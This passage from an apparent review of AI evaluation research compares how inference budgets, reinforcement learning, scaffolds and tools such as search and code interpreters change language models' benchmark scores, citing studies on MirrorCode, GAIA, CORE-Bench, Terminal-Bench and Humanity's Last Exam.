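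McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from each increase in budget on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and a set of short cybersecurity tasks. On the other three benchmarks where they measured this, a model's release date made little difference to how steeply its score rose. Most of the progress between generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, rather than from using fewer tokens.

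Newer models also gained less from splitting a budget into separate attempts. With the largest FrontierMath budget, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. This suggests that they can correct their own mistakes during a long run, whereas older models relied partly on starting again.

The largest budgets so far are in MirrorCode, a programming benchmark by Adamczewski, Owen and Rein. Epoch AI developed it with METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and match its output exactly, including on hidden tests. The 25 programs include data tools, interpreters and compression software. According to Epoch AI, each attempt could use up to 1 billion tokens, with a different limit for the largest programs.

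Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. It finished one task in 14 hours for \$251, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. Epoch AI and METR think that task would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. A single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost \$2,600. No model solved the most complex tasks. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt.

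MirrorCode shows that a model can work productively for far longer than most tests allow, at least when the goal is unusually precise. Most programming work doesn't come with a finished program to copy, and MirrorCode doesn't show how the same model would have done with a hundredth of the budget. The models had probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI found that they rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did, but it can't rule out that memory helped. In a discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a commenter who had worked on MirrorCode called its tasks less representative than METR's existing ones.

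### How much of the gain a user would get

In half of McFadyen and colleagues' runs, the scaffold told the model whether its answer was right. Real users often can't do this, because a person who asks a hard question about chemistry or ancient languages usually doesn't know the answer. This feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25 points with it and 9 points without it.

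On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was smaller, at 16 points against 13. Programmers often have tests they can run, so feedback is more realistic here. But the scaffold checked each answer against the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer who has just discovered a fault may not yet have a test for it. A proof checker is a better match for the experiment, because it gives a mathematician the same feedback it would give an evaluator.

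The scores without feedback overstate the models' performance in a different way, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is right, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then made it worse. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, since models that found a working repair kept it. In a small pilot, another model chose among the submissions and recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

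Choosing the best answer may also explain a puzzling result on HealthBench, where longer runs added almost nothing but splitting the budget into ten runs raised the measured success rate from 50% to 78%. A language model grades this benchmark. When McFadyen and colleagues compared its scores with those of two stronger graders, it was too generous about as often as it was too harsh. They argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but counting the best of ten attempts favors the generous errors. Grading errors may therefore account for some of the 28-point gain. This is not a serious problem on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

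AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because HealthBench differs from the software benchmarks in subject, tools and grading as well as in how easily a model can check its answers. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also rose with more compute when the model had no tools or feedback, which suggests that checking is not the whole explanation.

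### Does training add ability or make it easier to reach?

Newer models may use large inference budgets better because of how their developers train them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes successful reasoning more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or makes existing ones easier to reach. If it only makes existing abilities easier to reach, enough inference compute might bring them out of the original model without this training.

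*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Both had the same number of attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, the trained versions did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

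Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues argue that the training concentrates probability on reasoning that already works. The trained model may almost always solve a problem that the base model solves one time in ten, but no longer find a rarer solution to another problem.

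A base model that needs 128 attempts is still much less useful than a trained one that needs only one, because someone has to identify the right answer among the 128. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get right answers from base models without any checker, using only the probability $p(x)$ that the model assigns to each complete answer $x$. Their method tries to draw answers in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ set to 4, which makes likely answers much more likely relative to the rest.

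Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers can favour a different opening line from sharpening the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model has four possible answers. One has a probability of 40% and starts with one opening line, while the other three have a probability of 20% each and start with another. Ordinary sampling chooses the second opening 60% of the time. Squaring the probability of each complete answer gives the first opening a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the second a weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so the first is now more likely. The common method of lowering the temperature sharpens each token separately, so it would favour the second opening even more.

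No one can calculate $p(x)^\alpha$ for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. The program picks a random point in the current answer, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and compares the two versions. It always keeps the new version if the comparison favours it, and otherwise sometimes keeps it. The method builds an answer block by block and repeats this process ten times for each block. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model.

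| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The base model nearly matched the one trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics and science and beat it in programming, with no change to its weights. But much of the improvement came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computing. On MATH500, the lower temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained, and the other 6 took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The programming comparison also favors the new method, because the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. Karan and Du tested three small models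 and limited answers to about 3,000 tokens.

Several later papers dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning can't add abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the total number of solved problems can hide gains. If a model already solves a problem one time in eight, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve this result, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it solves fewer other problems. Chen and colleagues followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable after the base model had failed them 256 times. More went from solved to unsolved, so the total fell.

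They then changed the training to concentrate on problems the model was not yet solving. On a set of recent competition problems, the share solved within 256 attempts rose from 53% to 63%. On the other three benchmarks, the new method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. Failing all 256 attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

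In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence of a new ability. They invented a family of puzzles in a programming language that no model could have seen before, and a small Qwen model solved none of them in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, since a model that never succeeds gives the training algorithm nothing to reinforce. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 further training steps, the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved nearly all of them, including puzzles it had not trained on. If the original model could solve these puzzles at all, it did so too rarely for any practical amount of sampling to find a solution. But the new puzzles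 came from the same family as the training puzzles, and in other tests the trained models still struggled with problems that required a very different approach.

Showing the model some solutions is another way to get past the lack of early successes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this for a small number of problems near the limit of what each model could solve. After three rounds of this help followed by reinforcement learning, the models solved 9.8 percentage points more of the problems within 256 attempts than the base models did. Standard reinforcement learning lowered the share solved by half a point. The new ability came partly from a teacher, which fits the original finding of Yue and colleagues that training on a stronger model's reasoning extends what a model can solve.

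The length of training also seems to matter. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows what a model can do and that prolonged training can widen it. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training mostly taught a small model to present its answers in the right format. The trained model solved 29 problems that the base model had got wrong, but the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training also modestly improved the model's reasoning.

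Reinforcement learning can therefore do either, and which effect dominates depends on the training. Extra inference compute can replace much of the benefit of short training on problems a model sometimes solves, but it is a poor substitute when training has taught a method the model would almost never have found by itself. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest ones. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, newer models from leading companies solved tasks that older ones couldn't solve reliably even with millions of tokens. Some form of training must have made that difference, but the companies changed too much between releases for outsiders to tell how much came from reinforcement learning.

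## Experiments that change the scaffold around the same model

Measuring what a scaffold adds requires holding the model's weights, tools and inference budget fixed and changing only the loop around the model. Few studies hold all three fixed. A more elaborate scaffold usually makes more calls to the model and often adds its own tools, so an apparent gain from better organisation may come from extra compute or a better search engine.

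### A loop that checks its own proofs

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a scaffold for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six problems that each require a full proof. They ran it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and switched off web search, code and all other tools. In each run, a single model did all the work under different prompts.

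The scaffold first asks the model for a rigorous solution and tells it to report a partial result rather than guess. These first drafts were mostly poor. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning in one call. Huang and Yang found that this was too few for a typical Olympiad problem and that the first call almost always used them up. The model then reviews and improves its own draft, which gives it more tokens for reasoning.

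Next, the scaffold sends the solution back to the model with instructions to act as a strict examiner and list every fault without fixing any. The examiner separates critical errors, which break the proof, from justification gaps, where a step may be right but the argument for it is incomplete. An optional extra call removes mistaken complaints from the list. The model then uses the list to revise its solution and the examiner checks it again. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes five examinations, and gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

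Errors in five examinations by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the five add less certainty than independent examinations would. Huang and Yang did not measure the examiner's error rate, but they observed that it seldom missed a critical error and that running it again would very likely catch one it had missed.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. Huang and Yang report this as about 85.7%, which corresponds to 36 of the contest's 42 points. They compare it with results from MathArena, an independent project that tests models on new mathematics competitions. MathArena had each model generate 32 solutions to each problem and select the most promising one, which human graders then marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

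This comparison did not control for compute. The baseline had 32 attempts per problem, while Huang and Yang set no fixed number of rounds or runs for the pipeline. The baseline scores also come from MathArena's graders, while the pipeline's score comes from Huang and Yang's own report. But extra compute is probably not the whole explanation. If a proof takes more reasoning than fits into one call, none of 32 separate calls can finish it, but a loop that passes the draft from one call to the next can continue the work.

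MathArena later tested the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. The model alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. This test removes the doubt about who graded the pipeline, and Huang and Yang couldn't have fitted their prompts to the problems because they released their code before the contest. The pipeline still made many more calls than the model alone, so the 37-point gain combines the effects of the checking loop and the extra compute.

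### Three scaffolds on an assistant benchmark

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) came closer to a controlled experiment. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that may require browsing the web, reading files and combining several facts. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting any data. Five models attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), trying each question three times in each of three scaffolds.

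The baseline was a standard ReAct loop. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without using tools, and a fresh call carries it out. The planner-actor-rater scaffold adds a call that judges the answer and can send it back with a reason. The table gives the results for the harder questions.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap, in points | Largest gap without crashed runs |
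|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

The last two columns differ because a software fault ended 314 runs of the Claude models, all in the two planning scaffolds. The gap for Opus 4.7 is 14 points if these runs count as failures and 28 if they are left out. Counting them as failures penalizes the scaffolds for a fault in Anthropic's software. Leaving them out may make the planning scaffolds look better than they are, because the fault occurred when the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long context, so it probably ended long runs on difficult questions. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

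A more serious problem is that the scaffolds did not all have the same tools. The ReAct baseline had no text editor, and the model had to operate its web browser page by page. The other two scaffolds had a text editor and a search tool, usually the model company's own. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of the loop and the tools, as Starace acknowledges.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so tools can't explain differences between their scores. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in both, with a difference of 4 points if crashed runs count as failures and 1 point if they don't. The difference was also small for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. With a plan and no rater, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than in the other scaffold, and Haiku 4.5 scored at least 20 points lower. Much of the headline gap for Opus may therefore come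 from better search.

The gains did not come from extra computing. On the harder questions, the ReAct loop produced the most output tokens and averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. Planner-then-executor with Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the most accurate combination on these questions and the cheapest, at \$0.23 per right answer. But the best scaffold for a given task is hard to predict. Starace had predicted that planning first would help most on questions that come with a document to read, and the results did not support this.

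### A null result from METR

METR usually measures time horizons with two general scaffolds, ReAct and its own Triframe. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for advice, several times to propose actions and several more times to rate the proposals, then carries out the highest-rated one. Sceptics have asked whether these scaffolds understate what models can do, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their own coding products, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and compared the results with its existing measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

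METR tested the differences by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the results and recalculating the time horizons. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, though GPT-5 may have done slightly worse in Codex. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in both scaffolds, and raising it to 32 million in Claude Code barely changed the result. METR's earlier tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement.

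The bootstrap percentages show how often one scaffold was ahead but not by how much, so they don't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model meant for the Codex scaffold. It thinks GPT-5-Codex might do much better in that scaffold but doubts that the time horizon would more than double, though even a doubling would be a large gain.

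One possible reason for the null result is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work along the way, whereas METR's tasks run without anyone watching. In the run records, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was weak, and submitted it anyway.

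The three studies disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers, because they compared different things. METR compared capable scaffolds with each other. In all four pairings, the model could run commands, see the results and try again under either scaffold. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so each commercial scaffold was compared with the stronger of METR's two for that model. Huang and Yang's baseline was much weaker, because each attempt started from scratch and received no criticism. Their tasks also gave the model no outside feedback. Faulty code fails visibly when it runs, but a flawed proof looks much like a sound one until someone checks it, so adding a checker can help more with proofs than with code.

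Starace changed the tools as well as the loop, and ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off. The written plans may therefore have replaced reasoning the models would normally have done. The three studies suggest that moving from single answers to a loop with feedback can improve results a great deal, while replacing one good loop with another often adds little. But some models do very badly in a loop that works well for others.

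### When scaffolds change the ranking of models

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from CORE-Bench v1.1. Each of the benchmark's 39 tasks gives an agent the code and data behind a published study, and the agent must get the code running and reproduce the results. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold associated with the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 100% in CORE-Agent. A tester who used only CORE-Agent would have rated Opus 4.6 almost twice as high as GPT-5.4, although the two were within three points of each other in their own companies' scaffolds.

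GPT-5.4 accounts for 19 of the 26 failures in CORE-Agent. In 14 of the 26, the agent computed the wrong quantity, a mistake that was rare in the other scaffolds. GPT-5.4 could do the work, because it did so in Codex, but it may have misread what it was asked to do in CORE-Agent.

Such reversals are common on some benchmarks and rare on others, according to Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They analysed nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes results for many models and scaffolds on nine benchmarks. Their measure of agreement between scaffolds has a simple form when there are many tasks:

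$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to some models being better than others in every scaffold, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds. If $\rho$ is 1, all scaffolds rank the models in the same order. If it is close to 0, a ranking from one scaffold is almost no help in predicting the ranking from another. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't affect $\rho$.

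The estimates range from 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard. They are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58. CORE-Bench Hard is the earlier version of the benchmark on which GPT-5.4 lost 44 points when its scaffold changed, so an individual model can still do badly with a scaffold that doesn't suit it, even when agreement is good on average.

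Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding even an unlimited number of similar tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the missing information is about scaffolds. Rankings of complete systems, in which each model stays in a fixed scaffold, have a reliability of 0.94 or higher on all nine benchmarks, while the figures for models judged separately from their scaffolds range from 0.15 to 0.84. A weight-level test in one standard scaffold can therefore give a precise ranking that would not hold in another.

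### Tasks that only some scaffolds solve

Hardy and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the tasks that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved in five leading open-source scaffolds. Of the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4o solved 147 in the best scaffold, 52 in all five, and 184 in at least one. It therefore solved 37 issues in other scaffolds that it missed in the best one.

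The best of the five scaffolds solved 49% of the issues, and the same model solved 61% across all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that scaffolds designed by people leave a lot of ability unused. These figures exaggerate how much, because repeated attempts alone solve many more issues on this benchmark, as Brown and colleagues found. A fair test would compare the five scaffolds with five runs of the best one. Still, the 49% is only a lower bound on the share of issues the model can solve.

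ReCreate has one model write a scaffold for another. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the records of a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, on about 20 practice tasks from a subject. It looks for the causes of failures, then rewrites the smaller model's prompts, procedures, tools and stored notes. In software tasks, for example, agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submitted repair empty. Adding a check before submission alone raised the success rate by more than two points.

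GPT-5 mini averaged 66.2% across 13 sets of new tasks when it used scaffolds written by Opus, compared with 60.1% for the best of three general prompting methods designed by people. The gain was 12.5 points on problems using the NumPy programming library but only 1.4 on repairs to Django, a large web framework. GPT-5 mini's weights did not change, but Opus, the stronger model, had added its knowledge to the system as text. When GPT-5 mini rewrote the scaffolds itself, it scored below the human-designed methods in most subjects.

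### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

The main objection to this evidence is that scaffold gains may be temporary. As developers train more of the scaffold's work into the weights, a scaffold that an older model needed may not help a newer one. Guo and colleagues collected results from SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software issues, that seem to support this. The table gives each Claude model's lowest and highest scores across the scaffolds they list, including Anthropic's own.

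| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference, in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |

(Guo and colleagues put Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 in one group, with a spread of 7.7 points. The lowest score in that group belongs to Opus 4, so the table leaves it out.)

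The spread falls from 20 points to 4, partly because a model that already solves 77% of the issues can't gain as many points as one that solves 34%. The last column allows for this by showing what share of the failures in the worst scaffold disappeared in the best one, and that share falls much less. The table also covers six scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only three or four for each later model, and a larger set usually has a wider spread. Scaffolds may also have become more alike as their designers learned from one another.

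Simple scaffolds have caught up on this benchmark. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8%, against 77.6% for OpenHands, a much larger system with its own file editor and web browser. For tasks like these, a strong model seems to need little more than a way to run commands and read the output.

Results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, show much less sign of convergence. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with public scores in at least three scaffolds. The median difference between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points, and for 14 of the models it was at least 10 points. Recent models also varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 ranging from 58.0% to 76.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%.

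These are competition entries, so they may differ in prompts and budgets as well as in design. With Opus 4.6, the Meta-Harness scaffold scored 76.4% and the simpler Terminus 2 scored 62.9%, but Meta-Harness gave the model nearly ten times as much text to read per attempt. Part of the 13.5-point gain may therefore come from inference compute, which newer models often use better than older ones. But with GPT-5.3-Codex, the SageAgent scaffold beat Terminus 2 by nearly 14 points and typically finished sooner.

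To test the objection, Starace predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold. On GAIA's easier questions, leaving out the crashed runs, the prediction held for the three Claude models. The gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace concluded that the prediction had failed.

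That conclusion depends on the ReAct baseline, which had different tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the gaps on the harder questions are 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, much as Starace had predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, because it is a leading model but still gained 11 points from one planning scaffold over the other. Starace's data are therefore weak evidence that strong models remain sensitive to the structure of the loop, and fit at least as well with the idea that strong models make better use of good tools.

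### Models trained for their own scaffolds

Companies may also train a model to work in their own product, so testing it in an outside scaffold could understate its ability. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, tested this on ten long scenarios, such as building a computer game in stages. They ran each model in their own general scaffold and in agent toolkits from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the general scaffold, 47.1% in OpenAI's toolkit and 71.3% in Anthropic's. GPT-5.2 scored only 1.3 points higher in OpenAI's toolkit than in the general scaffold. It beat Opus 4.5 in the general scaffold but lost to it by 12.6 points when each model used its own company's toolkit.

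Li and colleagues suggest that Anthropic closely matched the model's training to the toolkit's prompts and tools, but their experiment can't confirm this. A simpler explanation is that the toolkit may just be good, since two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, also did better in Anthropic's toolkit, by 10.6 and 8.6 points. However, their developers may have trained them to work with it, as Li and colleagues propose. Ten scenarios are also too few to establish the size of the effect.

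Four studies have now compared Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own scaffolds with the same model in a general one, and their results differ widely.

| Tasks | General scaffold | Anthropic's scaffold | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon tasks | ReAct | Claude Code | No detectable difference in time horizon |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 7.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | 9.5 |
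| AgencyBench, ten scenarios | 50.8% | 71.3% | 20.5 |

The difference on CORE-Bench is only three tasks. Unlike METR's tasks, the AgencyBench scenarios include a simulated user who tells the agent which requirements it has failed to meet. This might favour Anthropic's toolkit, because it is closer to how people use Claude Code than an unattended run is.

A company's own scaffold can also produce its model's lowest score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this happened to Opus 4.6 with Claude Code and to Gemini 3.1 Pro with Google's Gemini CLI. Outside developers' scaffolds scored 18 and 21 points higher, probably in part because they were designed with this benchmark in mind. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, is partly about whether results from scaffolds designed for a benchmark should count. Neither a neutral scaffold nor the company's own reliably shows what a model can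 do, so an evaluator would learn more by trying both, along with the best outside design.

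## Experiments that add or remove tools and retrieval

The loops in Starace's comparison of scaffolds came with different tools, so better search may have produced much of the apparent gain. Tools need separate experiments because they can bring in results and information from outside the model, which rearranging model calls cannot do.

### What a tool can supply

A code interpreter can do work that a model could in principle do in writing. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. A model that gets each multiplication right 99.9% of the time would get all 400 right about 67% of the time. Two 100-digit numbers need 10,000 multiplications, and the chance of getting them all right falls to about one in 22,000. With a code interpreter, the model only has to write one line of code, and the answer is exact at either length.

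Search can give a model information that extra computing can't. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's knowledge ends in June 2026, so its weights can't contain the result of an election held that November. More reasoning might improve the model's guess about who won, but it would have to look up the result to know.

A proof checker adds certainty. A model can write a formal proof without one, but its own review of the proof may miss a mistake. (Systems that prove research-level results depend heavily on such checkers.)

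Files let a system store more than fits in the model's input. Scaffolds may also summarize earlier text, but a summary may leave out something important. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another method, which OpenAI introduced as an experimental feature of Codex. The model keeps notes that carry over when the input fills up. If the notes leave out a requirement or test result, the model can still find it, but only if it searches the earlier text.

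*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues formally that tools can add abilities. It defines a model's support as the set of outputs the model has a nonzero probability of producing for a given prompt. It proves that adding a deterministic tool, such as a code interpreter, makes the support strictly larger. According to a theorem the paper takes from earlier work, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can only redistribute probability within the base model's support.

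That theorem is compatible with the puzzle experiment of Sun, Cao and colleagues, because even an output with a probability of one in a billion belongs to the support. Such an output will almost never appear in practice, so the paper also uses a stricter definition that counts only outputs whose probability exceeds some threshold $\varepsilon$. The proof establishes that tools let a model produce some new outputs, but experiments are needed to find out how many of them are useful.

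*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) tested the small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a version trained to use code, on four sets of competition problems. Each version tried the problems both in plain text and with a program that ran its code and returned the results, and a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. If code only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, repeated attempts in text should eventually solve as many. The paper reports significantly higher scores with code on all four sets and concludes that code extends what the model can solve, although more attempts might still narrow the gap.

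The score of the version trained to use code fell sharply when the researchers stopped running the code it wrote. A model that has learned to rely on a tool may do worse without it than a similar model trained to work in text. The difference between scores with and without a tool can therefore exaggerate how much the tool adds.

### The same models with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. Its designers chose questions that are hard even for specialists and that a quick internet search won't answer. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on it with reasoning alone and with reasoning plus tools, with a limit of 1 million tokens in both cases. The tools let the model search the web, open pages, run code and write programs that call its other tools.

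The table adds results for earlier Claude models and for two models from other companies. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from a summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. That model had the same kinds of tools but could use up to 3 million tokens, with earlier text summarized every 50,000 tokens. The last three rows come from a review by CodingFleet and may reflect different tools and budgets.

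| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain, in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |

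The gains from tools are modest, no larger than the 8 to 16 points that McFadyen and colleagues got on the same exam from much larger token budgets without tools, though their models were older. Better weights made more difference than tools. Fable 5.1 without tools beat the last three models in the table with tools, and it also beat GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reports scored 57.2% with tools.

Fable 5.1 gained the least from tools. It scored 4.3 points higher than Opus 5 without tools but only 1.4 points higher with them, so some of what Opus 5 gained from search and code may already be in Fable 5.1's weights. The exam still had questions that Fable 5.1 missed and a system with tools could answer, since the next model scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. But a difference of a point or two in these gains means little, because CodingFleet's figures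 for Fable 5, 56.8% without tools and 64.5% with them, would make its gain 7.7 points instead of 6.0.

Tools made far more difference on Chartography, a set of 100 tasks from the company Surge AI that involve reading specialised charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. An answer counts as right if it falls within a range that experts set for that chart. The tools were a program for cropping the image and a container (an isolated computing environment) with the image file and standard software libraries. With these tools, Fable 5.1's score rose from 42.6% to 86.2%, Fable 5's from 36.6% to 84.2% and Opus 5's from 29.6% to 83.0%. The gap between the best and worst of these models shrank from 13 points to 3.

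The tools probably helped because the models understood the charts fairly well but couldn't see them precisely enough. Cropping gives a model a closer view of one part of the image, and code can measure positions in it. Later training supplied much of the same ability. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% without tools, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1 in the same table. Judged only by its score without tools, Fable 5.1 was one model generation away from this level of chart reading, but anyone could already reach that level by giving it an image cropper and some standard software.

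On ArXivMath, which takes problems from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, tools raised the score very little. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them. With four runs on each of 49 problems, the difference is 5 runs out of 196. The model may also have seen some of the abstracts in training, which would raise its score without tools and leave less for tools to add.

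### When retrieval does harm

The results on Humanity's Last Exam can't show how much of the gain came from retrieval, because the models received search and code together. Yao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of retrieval in their experiments with PaLM. The model did better on FEVER but slightly worse on HotpotQA when it reasoned in a loop with Wikipedia than when it only wrote out its reasoning. The loop also changed the form of the reasoning, so these differences may not be due to retrieval alone.

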